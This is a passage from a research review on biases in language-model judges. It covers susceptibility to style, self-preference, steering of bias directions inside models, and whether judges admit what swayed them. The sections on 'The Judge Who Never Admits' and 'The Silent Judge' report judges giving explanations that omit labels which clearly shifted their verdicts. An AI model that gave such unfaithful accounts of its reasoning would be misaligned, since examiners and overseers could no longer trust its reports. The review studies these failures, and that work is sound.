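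To test whether preference data can change these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on counterexamples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that people had rejected. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose for structure (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and flattery (from 40.6% to 44.4%), because the models had not been scoring either too highly and the retraining overcorrected.

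Preference data can therefore change how much a judge favors jargon. It is less certain that preference data caused this bias in the first place, since nobody trained the same models from the start on balanced data. The developers of GPT-4o and similar judges also don't publish their preference data, so outsiders can't check it for the same imbalance. Differences in training might explain some differences between judges. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), for example, one judge lacked the preference for length that three others had.

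### A taste for familiar text

Models learn by predicting text, so they may favour text they find easy to predict. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a judge gives each token in answers from its own model family about twice the probability it gives to tokens in other answers. Controlling for this difference cut the judges' estimated preference for their own family by 61%. The paper warns that this doesn't prove predictability causes the preference, because well-written text could be both easier to predict and better.

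Other evidence suggests that familiarity explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* measured self-preference among only the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, judges still scored 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges' preference for their own selections disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and severity, although those selections should have been the most familiar. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites work in which rewriting both answers in the same style removed a third to a half of self-preference, which suggests that style accounts for much of the effect but not all of it.

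### Inside a biased judge

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues looked for bias in the internal workings of language-model judges. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, with answers by six models. They made a favourable and an adverse version of each answer for each of seven biases, 63,000 versions in all. For four of the biases, they only added a label or note beside the unchanged answer. For the other three, a language model edited the wording or inserted a citation.

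The table gives the average score shifts for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored the original answers 5.84 out of 10.

| Bias | Favourable version | Shift, favourable | Shift, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Label naming a capable model as the source | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Verbosity | A few explanatory or linking phrases | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Bandwagon | Note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful | −0.46 | −1.56 |
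| Authority | A plausible academic citation | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Sentiment | A few neutral, scholarly terms | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Refinement | Statement that the answer has been carefully revised | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Diversity | Author from a well-regarded social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |

Adverse cues lowered scores far more than favourable ones raised them, and praise from other reviewers lowered scores too. All seven judges in the study gave answers lower scores when the cues were adverse, with average drops ranging from 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 (Qwen3 14B). Some of these penalties are defensible, because a note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful is evidence of a fault, even if the answer has not changed.

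Each layer of a language model turns the text read so far into a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. Xu and colleagues recorded these points in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B just before each model gave its score. Most altered answers lay some distance from the cluster of original answers. This distance alone proves little, because adding any sentence to an answer changes the numbers.

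The researchers therefore took pairs in which the alteration had changed the score by at least two points and estimated the direction from the original point to the altered one. Different methods of estimation agreed on roughly the same direction, especially in the deeper layers. They then intervened on the model as it read. If h is the list of numbers at one layer and v is the direction, they replaced h with

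$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where α sets the strength and sign of the change. With three kinds of adverse cue, adding the direction while the judge read an unaltered answer reproduced the biased scores. Subtracting it while the judge read an altered answer brought the score back close to the original.

A random direction of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect, so merely disturbing the model does not explain most of the change in scores. The direction for a different bias had roughly half the effect of the matching direction, so the biases partly overlap inside the model.

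Xu and colleagues conclude that these directions are sufficient to produce and undo biased scores, but they do not conclude that judges ordinarily use them. They treat steering as a way to study bias, not as a remedy. A direction might represent any reason to give a low score, fair or unfair, which would be consistent with the overlap between biases. One could test this by subtracting the direction while a judge marks answers with real errors. If those scores also rose, steering would be making the judge more lenient rather than fairer.

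The same directions helped predict which answers would lose at least a point. A simple predictor ranked pairs of one affected and one unaffected answer correctly 82% of the time, on benchmarks not used to fit it. A language model that read only the text was right 63% of the time. A school could in principle use such a predictor to send doubtful cases to a human marker, but only with an open model whose internal numbers it can read. The study used benchmark answers, so nobody knows whether the directions would also work for essays. It also shows how a bias operates inside a trained judge but doesn't identify what in the training produced it.

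### Does a judge's explanation reveal its bias?

Biased marks would be much easier to find if judges' explanations mentioned what had influenced them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They added invented labels to each pair, such as that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, and then swapped the labels. The judges had to choose the better text and briefly explain why.

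If a judge chose the first story 60% of the time when it had the newer date and 44% when it had the older one, the shift was 16 percentage points. These are results for the creative texts:

| Judge | Shift toward "2025" | Explanations that mention the date | Shift toward "educated" author | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
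| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The percentages cover all explanations, including those for verdicts that the labels did not change, so even accurate explanations would not need to mention the date every time. But if the date shifts a judge's verdicts by 16 points, accurate explanations should mention it in roughly 16% of cases, and GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned it.

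Averaged over all labels, shifts were larger for creative texts than for factual answers (23 points against 18), and mentions were rarer (2% against 10%). Larger shifts would be expected if judges rely more on other clues when quality is hard to check. The shifts for stories are also harder to excuse, because preferring a newer answer is more reasonable for a science question than for a story.

Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. On the factual questions, 46% of Qwen3 235B's explanations mentioned the authors' ethnicity, but swapping those labels hardly changed its verdicts. Gender had little effect on any judge, and none mentioned it. All six judges are now old, but *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani) found the same pattern in the slightly newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, with strong label effects that it almost never acknowledged.

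*Faithful or Fabricated?*, from May 2026, tested whether labels change a judge's explanation even when its verdict stays the same. Five small open-weight judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither should have won. Some labels attributed each paraphrase, accurately or falsely, to a language model or an older summarising program. Others were official-looking badges that contained no information.

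The paper reports that explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 when labels appeared but the verdict did not change. These values are hard to accept. The measure is (1 − c)/2, where c is the similarity of two explanations from −1 to 1. A difference of 0.78 would therefore mean a similarity of −0.56, but two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts should not be near opposites. The reported values may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably, which the paper also defines.

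In its clearer result, the judges saw false labels first and then the true ones. Under an ordinary prompt, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the texts were the same.

The proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, separates gathering evidence from judging. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note, without giving a verdict. The prompt then holds these notes fixed, and the judge scores each criterion from them alone. The total scores determine the ranking. With this procedure, judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after learning the true labels. Padding one summary moved the probability of choosing it by 0.04 to 0.11 under the ordinary prompt and by at most 0.02 under the new one.

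Merely telling the judge to reason through the four criteria made padding more effective, with shifts of 0.09 to 0.14. A judge may be more likely to count extra words as completeness when the prompt mentions completeness.

A serious gap in the test is that a judge could have passed perfectly by calling every pair a tie. Proof-Before-Preference judges called a tie 82% to 94% of the time when the texts were equally good and had no labels. Before using the procedure for essays, examiners would need to know that judges using it can still tell good essays from bad ones. The study also covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals.

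### Which failure does a remedy address?

Besides severity (b) and random error (e), a bias toward style or a missed error can move a judge's score away from the essay's true quality (q):

$$\text{score} = q + b + s + m + e,$$

where s is the bonus or penalty for style and m is the credit the essay keeps because the judge missed an error. Calibration on human-marked essays removes b and repeated calls reduce e, but neither affects s or m. Refitting a judge's attribute weights can reduce s but not m.

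Soumik compared prompting methods in April 2026, using experiments from the middle of 2025. Five judges chose between two chatbot answers or called a tie, for 400 pairs that people had also judged. The baseline was a minimal prompt. One method ran each comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders and called a tie if the verdicts differed. Another added a rubric with five criteria, and another asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The combined method used the rubric and the reasoning together, in both orders. The table gives each judge's agreement with people:

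| Judge | Baseline | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

With 20 comparisons against the baseline, chance alone would produce about one significant result at the 5% level. Soumik found five in a regression analysis. Correcting for the number of tests requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Three gains pass: the combined method for Claude, the combined method for Flash, and reasoning for Claude. In a simpler test of the same data, the p-value for reasoning with Claude rises from 0.0009 to 0.004 and no longer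 passes, leaving only the two gains from the combined method. The paper reports both counts in different places.

The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points, but it also raised Claude's net preference for formatted answers over plain ones from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone lowered Claude's preference to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Some of the gain in agreement may come from calling more ties. People called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, while Flash called 17 at baseline and 65 with the combined method.

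Nor did any method reduce the preference for length across all the judges. The table shows how two of the methods changed the net preference for an expanded answer, which already differed between model families:

| Judge | Baseline | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
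| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

The combined method strengthened the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. An examiner who adopted it because it improved agreement could end up with a judge that gives more credit for padding.

Reasoning can help with unnoticed errors. Soumik also used 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%, the only gain on this benchmark that remained significant after correction. Judging each pair in both orders significantly lowered accuracy for three judges, including GPT-4o, which fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. The scoring explains much of this loss. LLMBar has no true ties, so the method gets no credit when a judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. A single call would be right half the time on those pairs.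 In a school, a tie could be useful because it would send the pair to a human marker.

Examiners can prevent some reactions to style more directly by removing the stylistic feature before the judge sees the text. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting. In essays, layout is easy to standardise, and so is spelling when the rubric gives no marks for it. Confidence is hard to standardise because stating a claim more or less strongly changes its meaning.

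### Searching for unknown biases

All these remedies depend on someone knowing which bias to look for. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search, using a list that starts with seven biases. A larger model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to a bias on the list, and the judge under study then compares the two answers. When the judge picks the worse answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on that explanation. The teacher uses these explanations to propose new biases, and merges duplicates.

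Because explanations are unreliable, each proposed bias is then tested on the judge's behaviour. The teacher rewrites wrong answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, to appeal to the proposed bias. If the judge makes more mistakes than before, the bias is added to the list and the cycle repeats, up to four times.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small models, and fewer in the larger models of the Qwen 2.5 family. They included preferences for novel information and for answers that repeat the source word for word. The counts are probably too high, because the search accepted a bias if errors rose at all, even by an amount that chance could produce.

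The rewrites raised error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points, with the largest rise in mathematics (11.1 points), where the judges had originally made the fewest mistakes. This fits poorly with the idea that judges rely on style mainly when substance is hard to check. However, judges that were already close to guessing on the other tasks had less accuracy to lose.

Length may explain more of the effect than Lai and colleagues allow. On a second benchmark, the rewrites raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4% and Mistral 7B's from 34.7% to 54.7%. When the researchers cut the rewrites back to about the original length, the error rates were 27.9% and 36.1%. The researchers stress that a small rise remained, but most of the increase had disappeared. Cutting the text may also have removed some of the other cues, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase was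 due to length alone.

Lai and colleagues also retrained both models on preference data in which the losing answers appealed to the biases they had found. Like the counterexamples of Bharadwaj and colleagues, this training addresses reactions to style. Across all categories of the second benchmark, it lowered Mistral's error rate from 14.3% to 13.3% and Llama's from 21.5% to 20.3%. Training on the ordinary version of the same data instead raised the error rates to 20.6% and 23.2%. Ordinary preference training can therefore make a model a worse judge, though this experiment doesn't show that a preference for style was the reason.

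The researchers used ten of the biases to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, on which GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6 20.4%. They kept only pairs that had already fooled another model, so these rates show how much judges differ on examples chosen to mislead them but don't measure how often they fail in ordinary use.

### More judges or better ones

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of short statements were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

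$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of .391, n is 9/4.128, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/.391, or 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine were wrong.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the errors of repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model correlated at .94 to .97, and that mixing model families under the same prompt did not make the errors independent.

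These were short items with right answers, and judges grading essays might be more alike or less alike than the judges here. But in any task, averaging doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share. Using a stronger model seems more likely to reduce reactions to style, since padding affected MiniMax-M2.7 much less than Qwen3 1.7B, although MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Examiners may therefore gain more from testing several judges on matched versions of an answer and keeping the least biased than from averaging their scores. If three judges add 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 points for confident framing, their average adds 0.4, twice as much as the least biased judge.
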